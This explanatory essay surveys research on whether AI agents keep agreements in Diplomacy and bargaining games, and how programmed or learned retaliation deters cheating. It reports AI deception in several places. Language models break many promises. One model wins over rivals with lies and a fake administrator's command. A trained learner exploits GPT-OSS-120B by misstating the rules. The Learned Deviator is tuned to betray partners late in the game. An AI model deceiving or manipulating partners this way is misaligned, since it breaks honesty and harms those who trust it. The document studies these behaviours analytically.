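Two other types of agent do react to broken agreements. Both start out as Baseline Negotiators and compare their partner's orders with the contract after every turn. After a single breach, they treat that partner differently for the rest of the game.

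Once an agent cheats, a Binary Negotiator makes no more proposals to that agent and turns down any that agent offers, but otherwise plays to win as before. This resembles grim trigger, except that the cheat can still look for deals with the other players, and the Binary Negotiator does nothing to stop the cheat from winning.

A Sanctioning Agent actively tries to make the cheat lose. It normally picks the orders that maximise its own estimated chance of winning, *V*ᵢ. After agent *j* breaks a contract with it, it maximises

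*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ⱼ is the cheat's estimated chance of winning and α sets how much the sanctioner cares about reducing it. At α = 0 it ignores the breach. As α grows very large, it cares only about making the cheat lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1, which gives the two aims equal weight.

Suppose Red has broken a contract with Green, a Sanctioning Agent, and Green has three sets of orders to choose from.

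| Green's orders | Green's chance | Red's chance | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance elsewhere | 20% | 25% | 20 | −5 |
| Block Red's advance | 18% | 15% | 18 | 3 |
| Attack Red with everything | 12% | 11% | 12 | 1 |

Before the breach, Green would have advanced elsewhere. Now it blocks Red, which lowers its own chance of winning by 2 points and Red's by 10. Green doesn't launch an all-out attack, because that would lower its own chance by another 6 points and Red's by only 4 more. It would choose that attack if α were above 1.5.

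The 12 points that Green and Red lose go to the other five players, none of which punished Red. This gives each player a reason to leave the punishing to others, but Sanctioning Agents can't do that because they are programmed to punish. Kramár and colleagues looked separately at whether such agents would have reason to stop punishing.

A Sanctioning Agent responds only to breaches of its own contracts, so its sanctions are a form of direct reciprocity. If Red cheats Green, Blue goes on dealing with Red as before. If several players have cheated the same Sanctioning Agent, it subtracts all of their chances of winning from its own. The changed goal also affects which contracts it accepts. Green may now prefer one deal with Blue over another because it hurts Red more. Sanctioning Agents never break contracts themselves.

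### How many agents have to punish?

To test these defences, Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six Conditional Deviators and filled the remaining seats with one type of defender. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the advantage of deviating and in some settings won more often than the Deviators. When there were only a few Binary Negotiators, though, the Deviators could still have the advantage.

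Sanctioning Agents did better against Conditional Deviators than Baseline Negotiators had. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, with at least four of the seven players, each Conditional Deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. The Deviators were running the same program that had won two to three times as often against Baseline Negotiators, and only their opponents' response to a breach had changed.

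The number of cheats probably matters because a lone cheat soon makes several enemies. It breaks a contract as soon as it sees any gain, often early in the game, and every sanctioner it has cheated then works against it until the end. If most players are cheats, each sanctioner has many targets and few allies. Weakening one cheat may then mainly help another, so the punishment sets the sanctioner back and does little for honest agents.

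The sanctioners in these majorities did well even though punishing a cheat sets back the player who does it. The average win rate across all seven players is always about 14%, so if the cheats win less often than the sanctioners, the sanctioners must average more than 14%. But these win rates don't show whether a single sanctioner would do better by leaving the punishment to others, because all the defenders in a game follow the same rule.

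These games also don't show that punishment made any agent more honest. A Conditional Deviator compares its options in the same way whether or not its partners punish cheating, and it keeps cheating after the punishment starts. The experiment shows that this kind of cheat loses when punishers are the majority. To test whether punishment changes an agent's behaviour, Kramár and colleagues built a cheat that could adapt, called the Learned Deviator.

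### What the designers fixed in advance

A defender can identify every breach of its own contracts and never accuses an honest partner, because players reveal all their orders at the end of a turn and a contract defines exactly which orders it allows. This accuracy makes it practical for defenders to respond to one breach with permanent hostility. If they wrongly saw a breach in 5% of the contracts that a partner kept, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 contracts, and two honest agents would often end up as enemies.

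Kramár and colleagues also froze the policy and value networks, which had been trained on games without negotiation. The value network's input includes the position on the board but not the history of promises. Its estimate of a cheat's chance of winning is therefore the same whether the victim will forgive the breach or attack the cheat for the rest of the game. Because a Conditional Deviator cannot predict its punishment, it is a poor model of a cheat that weighs the risks.

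All the agents also shared the same networks, so an agent simulating another's moves used the same network that the other would use to choose them. Such knowledge can be very valuable. Anthony and colleagues found that an agent designed to exploit six copies of another could win up to 48% of its games. Agents from different developers would know less about one another and would probably be worse at judging which deals were good and which betrayals were profitable.

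The retaliation was a programmed rule. The researchers set what would trigger it, how long it would last and how much the agent would sacrifice to carry it out. No agent learned from experience that punishing a cheat was worthwhile.

Finally, the agents could communicate only by proposing and choosing contracts. They could not explain a move, make a vague promise or lie about anything except whether they would comply. Language models now play Diplomacy in ordinary English, which makes broken promises much harder to spot. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had four language models play as France in eight games each. They used one instance of GPT-4o to find France's promises in its messages and another to check them against its next orders. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

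The models broke 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Mistakes may also explain part of the difference, because a failure to act counted as a broken promise. A player can often stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting another unit requires a correct order, and the game rejected 6 to 14% of the orders that models issued in the main benchmark.

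The judge's reliability was also uncertain. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages, with different amounts of randomness, and found 84% agreement and a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three runs used the same model, so these figures measure its consistency, not its accuracy. A Sanctioning Agent that relied on such a judge would risk punishing partners that had kept their word.

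An agent that breaks an agreement can also use ordinary language to try to avoid punishment. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues had all the other players start out regarding Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over. An attempt succeeded if a player stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, which might not have changed that player's moves. One small model, Mistral Small, played all six opponents. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a message disguised as an administrator's command succeeded in 31%. None of these messages would have changed how a Sanctioning Agent acted, because nothing in its program allows it to forgive.

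## How honest does a cheater become once it adapts to punishment?

To see how a cheater would adapt to punishment, Kramár and colleagues tuned the Learned Deviator to win against six Sanctioning Agents. The tuned agent kept more than 99% of its contracts. It tended to break the others late in the game, and it won more than half of the games in which it broke one.

### When the Learned Deviator cheats

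The Learned Deviator starts each game by behaving like an honest Baseline Negotiator, but on each turn when it has a contract, it estimates two quantities before choosing its orders.

The immediate gain from cheating, φ, is the agent's chance of winning with the best orders it can find minus its chance with the best orders that respect its contracts. If Red would have a 45% chance of winning by breaking a contract with Green and 38% by keeping it, φ is 7 percentage points.

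The other quantity, ψ, roughly measures how much retaliation could hurt. The agent identifies the strongest player it has a contract with, and ψ is the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of the other five players. The table shows how this works for Red in four invented positions.

| Position if Red cheats | Red | Green, its strongest partner | Other five together | ψ |
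|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven players equal | 14% | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| Green is a serious rival | 35% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Green is weak | 45% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Red and Green dominate | 48% | 46% | 6% | 6% |

A weak Green can do little to punish a betrayal. When Red and Green dominate, Green could punish Red severely, but it already has strong reason to hold Red back, so Red loses little by making an enemy of it.

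The Learned Deviator cheats on the first turn when φ is above one threshold and ψ is below another. Suppose the thresholds are 5 points and 10%. Red would break its contract with the weak Green for a gain of 7 points, but would keep its contract with the serious rival even if cheating gained 12. After its first betrayal, Red behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game, breaking any contract when it sees the slightest gain. Kramár and colleagues reason that a victim will never sign another contract with the cheat, so it has one chance per victim per game and only has to decide when to take it.

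Neither quantity accounts for the punishment, so φ overstates what a breach is worth. The thresholds correct for this crudely. A cheater with a low threshold for φ takes small gains early, is punished for them, and loses more games, so tuning favours a higher threshold.

### How much did it learn?

Kramár and colleagues set the two thresholds by grid search, trying many combinations of values and keeping the best. They tested each combination in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The Learned Deviator learned only through this search and didn't adapt during a game. It couldn't set different thresholds for different partners, or cheat once and go back to keeping its word. It also couldn't steer a negotiation towards a contract that would leave its partner vulnerable, because it considered cheating only after it had signed.

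The designers also chose what the cheat should pay attention to. A cheat with more freedom might find better opportunities, so these results don't show the most an adaptive cheat could gain. The Sanctioning Agents didn't adapt. They kept trusting a partner that had not yet cheated them, even in the positions where the Learned Deviator was most likely to cheat.

| Result for the best thresholds | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
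|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that the agent won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent across all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage in the last row is a ratio, so the Learned Deviator won 1.7% more often than each Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal. If the seven win rates add up to 100%, the Learned Deviator won about 1,449 times in 10,000 games under Mutual Proposal and 1,441 under Propose-Choose, compared with an equal share of about 1,429.

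An advantage this small could be luck. Under Mutual Proposal it amounts to about 83 extra wins in 40,000 games, while chance alone could easily move the total by 130 in either direction if the games were independent. Choosing the best of many combinations also tends to favour a lucky one, so the true advantage may be smaller or zero. But a well-tuned cheater should never do worse than an honest agent, because it can set thresholds so strict that it never cheats.

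### Deterrence or patience?

Kramár and colleagues conclude that sanctions made communication in these games almost entirely truthful, and there is good evidence that the sanctions caused the change. With very loose thresholds, a Learned Deviator would behave much like a Conditional Deviator, which cheated often and beat partners that never retaliated, but lost to a majority of Sanctioning Agents because they did retaliate.

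A cheat has no such reason for restraint when its partners do not fight back. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) tested language models in a variant of the game and found that a single defector could exploit the rest. The models disarmed while their neighbours acted aggressively, and they kept attributing peaceful motives to the defectors long after the attacks began. Newer models may behave differently, but a cheat tuned against these players would have had little reason to wait until turn 82.

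Yet the Learned Deviator still plays to win, and it keeps its promises only while doing so helps. Its rule roughly matches the condition for honesty in a repeated game, which is that a breach must gain less than the later punishment takes away. In Diplomacy, the gain from a breach tends to grow as the game goes on, while punishment does less damage because fewer turns remain for retaliation. This is the same problem that makes cooperation break down before a known last round, and it affects the agent even if the agent doesn't know which turn will be the last.

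Kramár and colleagues cite research on human Diplomacy players who also kept their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game, and they find the resemblance striking. They suggest that the game's design may explain it, because it rewards breaking an agreement when the victim would find it hard to respond. The resemblance is also partly built in, because the researchers gave the agent a measure of how hard it would be for the victim to respond.

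The Learned Deviator won 53% of the games in which it cheated, but much of this success came from choosing the right games. It cheats when its victims are weak or when it is one of two dominant players, and in such positions it may well have been winning already. All seven agents play the same way until one cheats, so without any cheating the Learned Deviator would win one game in seven. Under Mutual Proposal, cheating raised its win rate across all games by about 0.2 percentage points. If it cheated in 5% of games, cheating must have added about 4 points to its chance of winning each of them, so that chance would have been about 49% anyway. If it cheated in only 1% of games, the betrayals would have raised its chance of winning them from about 32% to 53%.

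Both interpretations are therefore correct, but they lead to different predictions. The agent's record depends on how often it finds a large gain and a weak victim, so it is a less reliable guide to how the agent would behave elsewhere than it would be if punishment had made the agent honest in general. In a game where such chances came up every few turns, the agent would break many more contracts with the same thresholds.

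### What the 99.8% leaves out

An agent that signs one contract per turn for 110 turns and breaks only the last has honoured 99.1% of them. If it does this in one game out of ten and is honest in the other nine, the figure rises to 99.9%. These percentages count every contract equally, although many of the honoured ones mattered little and the broken one may have decided the game.

Many of the kept contracts also required no honesty. A peace contract is easy to honour when the two players' units cannot reach each other, and even a Conditional Deviator keeps a contract when it sees nothing to gain by breaking it. Punishment further lowers the number of breaches by limiting the opportunities to cheat. If victims never sign with the cheater again, even an agent that betrays all six of its opponents can break only six contracts in a game.

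The two percentages are not directly comparable either. An agent can sign more contracts per turn under Mutual Proposal than under Propose-Choose, so the same number of betrayals would make up a smaller share of the total.

Weighting each contract by how much the agent would gain from breaking it would show more clearly how honest the agent is. Suppose an agent signs 100 contracts. It would gain nothing by breaking 90 of them, 1 point by breaking each of another nine, and 12 points by breaking the last. If it breaks only the last, it keeps 99% of its contracts but forgoes just 9 of the 21 points it could have gained, or 43%. Researchers could calculate this figure for the Learned Deviator, since it already estimates φ every time it has a contract.

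Sorting promises by type is a simpler way to see where breaches fall, which a single average hides. In the language-model games that Duffy and colleagues ran, Kimi K2 broke 49.3% of its non-aggression promises but 29.9% of its promises to stay neutral. Models were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours, which are natural allies early on and rivals later.

The overall percentage is least useful to a partner when the stakes are highest. After 80 turns of perfect compliance, an honest agent and a Learned Deviator have the same record. A partner that trusts an agent more the longer it behaves well will be most exposed just when the Learned Deviator's thresholds are met.

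### Would the sanctioners keep punishing?

The Learned Deviator was the only agent in these games that could adjust its behaviour. Kramár and colleagues also considered what might happen if Sanctioning Agents could break contracts themselves or stop punishing others. They describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near equilibrium, meaning that an agent could still gain a little if it alone changed its behaviour.

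A Sanctioning Agent could switch to cheating by copying the Learned Deviator, which keeps its word for most of the game and betrays a weakened partner near the end. If the Learned Deviator's small advantage is real, the switch would help that agent. But as more agents switched, each remaining Sanctioning Agent would have more breaches to punish, and Kramár and colleagues note that punishers lose more by punishing when many agents cheat.

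The other change is to stop punishing. Punishing a cheater lowers the punisher's own payoff and does nothing to deter the cheater in that game, because its thresholds are already set. The threat works only because the researchers tuned the Learned Deviator over tens of thousands of games in which its victims always retaliated. A single agent that gave up retaliating would avoid the loss immediately, and the cheater would behave no differently until someone retuned it. This is second-order free-riding, made worse by the delay between punishment and its benefits.

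Successful deterrence can also weaken agents' willingness to punish. While nobody cheats, an agent that would retaliate plays exactly like one that would not, so training favors neither. If some agents lose the tendency to retaliate, cheating becomes more profitable and the remaining punishers bear more of the burden. Bachrach and Kramár warn that such incentives could gradually erode cooperation. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues note that simple repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma may have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium.

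Their first suggestion is to have the same agents play many games of Diplomacy against one another, so that a betrayal on turn 93 would have consequences beyond turn 110. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) states a formal version of this argument for two agents that sign a contract and then play infinitely many episodes of the same game. If they value future episodes highly enough, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both always comply, sustained by a grim-trigger threat applied to whole episodes.

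How much agents must value future games to stay honest depends on who remembers a betrayal. Suppose cheating late in a game raises an agent's chance of winning it by 4 percentage points. If all six opponents then refuse to deal with the cheater in later games, its chance of winning each might fall from 14% to about 6%, roughly the silent agent's win rate against six negotiators. With that 8-point loss per game, honesty is worthwhile if the chance of another game is at least one-third. If only the victim remembers and the cheater loses 1 point per game, that chance must be at least 80%. The agents would also have to recognise one another from game to game, and a known final game would restore the incentive to cheat.

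Kramár and colleagues did not test repeated games of Diplomacy, or the reputation systems and courts that they also mention.

### When both sides learn

Other experiments let every agent learn, although in simpler games. Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, trained three agents that could give chips to one another or discard them. With contracts backed by punishment, the agents at first shared the reward equally. They later learned to form alliances in which two agents contracted to give each other chips and took half the reward each, leaving the third with nothing. These agents still gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues think this is probably because the agents did not always keep their contracts, so some of the original fear and greed remained.

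*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) shows how learning agents can reach agreement without learning to carry out the threats that might support it. In its game, designed to study decisions by consensus, two agents take turns making a modest or a demanding proposal. The other agent can support the proposal, stand aside or veto it, and it passes unless vetoed. Some vetoes put the pair into a punishment phase, which may end when a proposal passes. Both agents learn by trial and error from their payoffs.

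After two million rounds with a continuation probability of about 0.96, proposals passed in 95.1% of rounds. Van Elteren and Kleshnina worked out the rule each agent was following and checked whether the agent could gain by changing it. In 88.9% of pairs, neither agent could gain in the situations the pair normally reached. When the check covered every possible situation, including the punishment phase, only 0.3% of pairs passed. The agents had spent 0.1% of their most recent rounds in that phase, so they had little chance to learn what to do there.

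The researchers then gave the agents more experience of punishment by putting each pair into that phase 100 times, with 2,000 rounds of learning after each. For comparison, they gave other copies of the same pairs equal training without putting them into that phase. In the comparison copies, 38.8% of agents had a rule of vetoing, during punishment, the kind of proposal they themselves would make, compared with 18.6% of agents with the added experience of punishment. Standing aside gave them a chance to end the punishment and return to normal. The share of rounds in which a proposal passed with an agent standing aside was 83.6% in both groups, so that figure alone doesn't show the change.

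Agents that started in an equilibrium also left it. With a lower continuation probability, van Elteren and Kleshnina started 600 pairs on rules that included a credible threat to veto demanding proposals during punishment. All 600 pairs abandoned those rules within 300 rounds, usually after one agent began vetoing demanding proposals in ordinary play too. The agents were still experimenting and learning from noisy results, so they could drift away from rules that neither had a reason to leave.

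These results depend on what the agents expect at the start. Only 0.3% of pairs passed the full check when agents started out expecting nothing from any action. When they started with high expectations, which encourage them to try more options, between 38% and 39% of pairs passed, and repeated disputes no longer did much to reduce their willingness to veto. The agents in this game also make no promises, and a veto breaks no agreement, so the experiment is evidence about whether learned threats last, not about whether agents keep their word.

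## Can agents learn to retaliate, or must retaliation be built in?

Kramár and colleagues programmed their Sanctioning Agents to retaliate, while van Elteren and Kleshnina's learning agents started with credible threats but abandoned them. Other researchers have trained agents that learn to respond to greedy behavior by acting greedily themselves, but each group had to add something to ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a motive to punish, a new learning rule or a wider range of partners.

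### Why ordinary training ends in defection

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, including a partner that is also learning. Suppose Green and Red are learning to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If Green defects, Red's training will later push Red towards defection too. Green's update leaves out the resulting loss to Green because it treats Red as fixed, and Red's update has the same omission.

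In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs.

Language models start out more cooperative, but this training can make them stop cooperating. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own points against copies of themselves. They renamed the moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B to make the game harder to recognise. Every model's score began above the score for mutual defection and fell towards it. In two games about dividing items, the Qwen models briefly did better before they too became greedy.

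### Building in a switch or a motive

One solution is to let agents learn how to cooperate and how to defect, but program when they switch between the two. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, did this in a game called Coins. A player scores 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained one policy to maximise the players' combined score and another to maximise only the agent's own score.

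The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes an unexpected move, it simulates the rest of the game with that move and with the cooperative one, to estimate how much the partner gained. Once these gains pass a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then cooperates again.

Two such agents averaged 63 points each, while two unconditional cooperators averaged 68 and two defectors averaged 2. A grim-trigger version also scored 2, because it treated any move that differed from its own version of cooperation as defection. Judging moves by their effect avoids this problem, since there may be many harmless ways to cross a board.

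*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) instead builds in a motive to punish and lets the agents learn what to punish. The agents can zap one another, and all of them can see who zapped whom and what the target looked like. Each agent trains a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment and a penalty for zapping otherwise.

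In one of their games, berries grow faster if the agents plant mostly one colour, but each agent would rather eat than plant. Groups with the built-in motive settled on a colour more often and earned more, even after counting the harm from punishment. They punished about as often as ordinary learners, so the improvement came from whom they punished. But early accidents could decide which colour became the norm, and in some groups punishment led agents to plant blue berries, which none of them preferred.

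Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. In another game, when it kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier no longer received examples of it and may have stopped classifying it as disapproved.

### Steering a partner that is learning

Foerster and colleagues objected that methods like Lerer and Peysakhovich's write reciprocity directly into the algorithm. They changed what the agent's update takes into account instead. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how Green and Red behave, and *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) Green's expected score. An ordinary update changes θ₁ to increase this score while holding θ₂ fixed. Their method, known as LOLA, instead increases

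*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that Red's next update is expected to make. This change depends on how Green behaves. If Green always defects, Red's update will favour defection, but if Green rewards cooperation and punishes defection, Red's update will favour cooperation. LOLA can therefore discover that reciprocity is useful without a programmed rule for when to retaliate.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and Foerster and colleagues reported an 81% probability that they played tit-for-tat. The figure for ordinary learners was 20.8%, but this can't mean that a fifth of those pairs cooperated, because their average would then have been about −1.8 instead of −1.98. The scores are therefore clearer evidence than the tit-for-tat probabilities.

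LOLA agents also outscored ordinary learners when the two played each other, −1.28 to −1.54. Learning to influence a partner can therefore benefit one side more than the other, although both sides did better than two ordinary learners playing each other.

LOLA needs to know the partner's parameters, which agents from competing developers would be unlikely to share. In a version of Coins, LOLA agents with this access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from their partner's moves, they did so about 60% of the time. *COLA* (2022) also points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, so two LOLA agents model each other wrongly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a successor that needs no explicit model of the partner, and notes that the complex strategies it learned surprised its researchers.

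Piche and colleagues point out that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that needs less computation, and tested it in a new game where agents could also lie.

### A game in which lies come to light

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a different hand (rock, paper or scissors). Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one unrestricted message, then each proposes how many coins to keep. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and the proposals, so each can check whether the other lied.

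The player with the winning hand does best by asking for all ten coins, so only the player with the losing hand faces a dilemma.

| Choice of the player with the losing hand | Its points | Its partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for no coins | 0 | 100 |
| Ask for ten coins | 5 | 50 |

A greedy player gains 5 points, and the partner loses 50. Since each player has the winning hand about half the time, both average 50 points per round if they always cooperate and 27.5 if they are always greedy. If one greedy proposal ended cooperation for good, the player who made it would lose an average of 22.5 points in every later round. Cooperation would therefore be worthwhile at any continuation probability above about 0.18, compared with 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Retaliation is unusually powerful in this game, but the agents still have to learn to use it.

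### How a partner's greed becomes a learned punishment

Reinforcement learning often adjusts an agent according to the advantage of an action, which is how much better the agent did after taking it than it would usually have done. Training favours actions with a positive advantage. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace the agent's advantage *A* with

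*A* + βγ*SB*

Here *B* is the partner's advantage in the same round. *S* is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting for more. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training favours actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well (*S* is positive) and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly (*S* is negative).

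For example, suppose Green has the winning hand in the first of two rounds of Trust-and-Split and the losing hand in the second. In each round, the player with the losing hand has so far been equally likely to ask for ten coins or none. If Red asks for ten coins in round one, Green earns 50 points instead of 100, which is 25 below its average. If Green asks for ten coins in round two, it earns 2.5 points more than its average and Red earns 25 less than its own.

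Piche and colleagues divide points by 100 and set β to 2 in this game. The following results for Green's choice in round two count only the points from each round and ignore discounting.

| Red in round one | Green in round two | Green's advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | +0.025 | 2 × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = +0.125 | +0.150 |
| Greedy | Generous | −0.025 | 2 × (−0.25) × 0.25 = −0.125 | −0.150 |
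| Generous | Greedy | +0.025 | 2 × 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.125 | −0.100 |
| Generous | Generous | −0.025 | 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = +0.125 | +0.100 |

Ordinary training uses only Green's advantage, so it favours greed whatever Red did. With the added term, training favours answering greed with greed and generosity with generosity. Over many games, Green learns something like tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own score and chooses actions more often the more those actions raise its score. If a choice by Red helped Green, Green can then encourage Red to repeat it by making sure it also turns out well for Red. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA multiplies advantages in a similar way, though its formula does not show this directly.

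*S* can become positive again when the agent's results improve, whereas a Sanctioning Agent's hostility is permanent. Advantage Alignment also applies its formula only in training, so the finished agent plays as it has learned to, without calculating anyone's advantage.

Whether this counts as learned retaliation depends on how much the designers can build in before it stops being learned. Nobody told the agents which proposals to punish or for how long, and they had to discover how to punish through language. But the designers chose a learning rule that rewards hurting a partner after bad results, even when the agent loses points by doing so.

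### Cooperating without being exploited

Piche and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways: ordinary training, which rewarded each agent for its own points; joint-total training, which rewarded it for both players' points; and Advantage Alignment. They repeated the training eight times with different random seeds. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

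| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint total | Joint total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Joint total | Ordinary | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint total | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the joint total did best with one another but were easy to exploit. They must sometimes have given up coins that were worth more to them, because they would have averaged 25 points against a greedy partner if they had always asked for all ten coins when they had the winning hand.

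Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the possible gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. A greedy partner earned 50.6 points from an unconditional cooperator but only 30.0 from an agent trained to retaliate, less than the 41.6 that retaliating agents earned with one another. In one game, the retaliating agent answered a greedy proposal with a greedy one of its own, then resumed cooperation once its partner did.

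The researchers also instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the games about dividing items.

### Training a new agent to exploit the retaliator

An agent that resists greedy partners it has met before may still have a weakness that a new one could find. Piche and colleagues therefore trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a partner that no longer changed.

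When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to low reasoning, the learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes misstated the rules. For example, when it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in one example it spent its reasoning on arithmetic without considering that its partner might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also set to low reasoning, gave a similar result. Stronger models might not fall for these tricks, but the learner found them without being told to deceive.

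Ordinary training produced a cooperative learner instead when the partner had been trained with Advantage Alignment. Lerer and Peysakhovich had seen the same effect in Coins, where new learners exploited a partner that always cooperated but learned to cooperate with one that retaliated. So an ordinary learner can become cooperative if its partner already punishes greed.

The test might have missed some cheating at the end of the game. The other agent cannot retaliate after the tenth round, so a learner with the losing hand could safely take 5 points then. It would have that hand only half the time, so this would add 0.25 points to its average per round, too little to notice on a training curve.

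### Did the agents punish lying or greed?

In Trust-and-Split, agents with ordinary training told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins. A test that counted only false statements would not have detected this failure to cooperate.

Being honest probably didn't lower their scores. If both agents ask for ten coins whatever they hear, a lie can't change the result, so training doesn't favour lying. Lying is useful against a partner that acts on messages. Suppose Red truthfully says that it has rock, and Green, which has scissors, claims to have paper. If Red believes this and gives up the coins, Green earns 10 points instead of the 5 it could get by asking for all ten coins without lying, and Red earns nothing instead of 50. GPT-OSS-120B did act on messages, and the learner became misleading when playing against it.

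Advantage Alignment has no term for truthfulness. *S* becomes negative when an agent does worse than usual, so the rule punishes a partner's greed whether the partner lied, broke a promise or openly announced that it would take everything. A lie that harmed nobody would leave *S* unchanged and go unpunished.

Even so, it seems to have encouraged honest communication, because the truth helped both agents once they stopped competing for every coin. In six of the eight runs, the agents learned to ask for nearly ten coins with the winning hand and almost none with the losing hand. An agent that has rock can't tell whether its hand wins unless it knows whether its partner has paper or scissors, so the messages must usually have been informative.

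This link depends on the game. A player with the losing hand profits from a lie only by asking for coins that a cooperative player would give up, and both players see the hands and proposals afterwards. If the hands stayed secret, a successful liar would look like an honest player with the winning hand. Only the untrained tit-for-tat model was explicitly told to punish lying. It was instructed to defect if its partner had lied or been greedy. To separate lying from greed, researchers could pair the trained agents with one partner that lies but divides the coins fairly, and another that tells the truth but takes everything.

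### How reliable is the training?

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5 points, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines fairly successful agents with failures. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those used to train it, which eventually spoiled its output. Duque and colleagues also prove that the term they add to the learning rule has no effect once agents are in equilibrium. Permanent greed is an equilibrium, so the added term does not help agents leave it.

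The two failed runs may also explain why retaliating agents seemed to partly exploit unconditional cooperators. If those runs played like ordinary greedy agents, removing them turns the retaliating agents' lead of 44.9 points to 37.1 into about 43 points for each side. In a similar game without messages or private values, the same correction still leaves the retaliating agents ahead by about 131 to 114, so failed runs don't account for all of the exploitation there. The retaliating agents trained against themselves and earlier copies, so they had little reason to learn restraint towards a partner that never fights back.

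The method did not transfer easily to another model either. Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3 7B Instruct with the settings they had used for Qwen, and all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed output. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the failures show that the method is fragile but don't rule out that it could work with Olmo.

Even for Qwen, the method depends on several details. Without the added term, agents averaged 29.0 points in Trust-and-Split. They averaged 27.0 when advantages were calculated without comparing games that had the same hands. That comparison prevents an unlucky deal from looking like a bad result, and without it an agent might learn to punish its partner for bad luck. Setting β too high let agents increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

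Training also requires the partner's advantages, which are calculated from its rewards. A developer that trains both agents has this data, but competing companies are unlikely to share it.

### Learning without the partner's rewards

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates its partner's interests by putting itself in the partner's position. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected score and a punishing policy by subtracting it. A preset rule determines when the agent switches between the two, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method.

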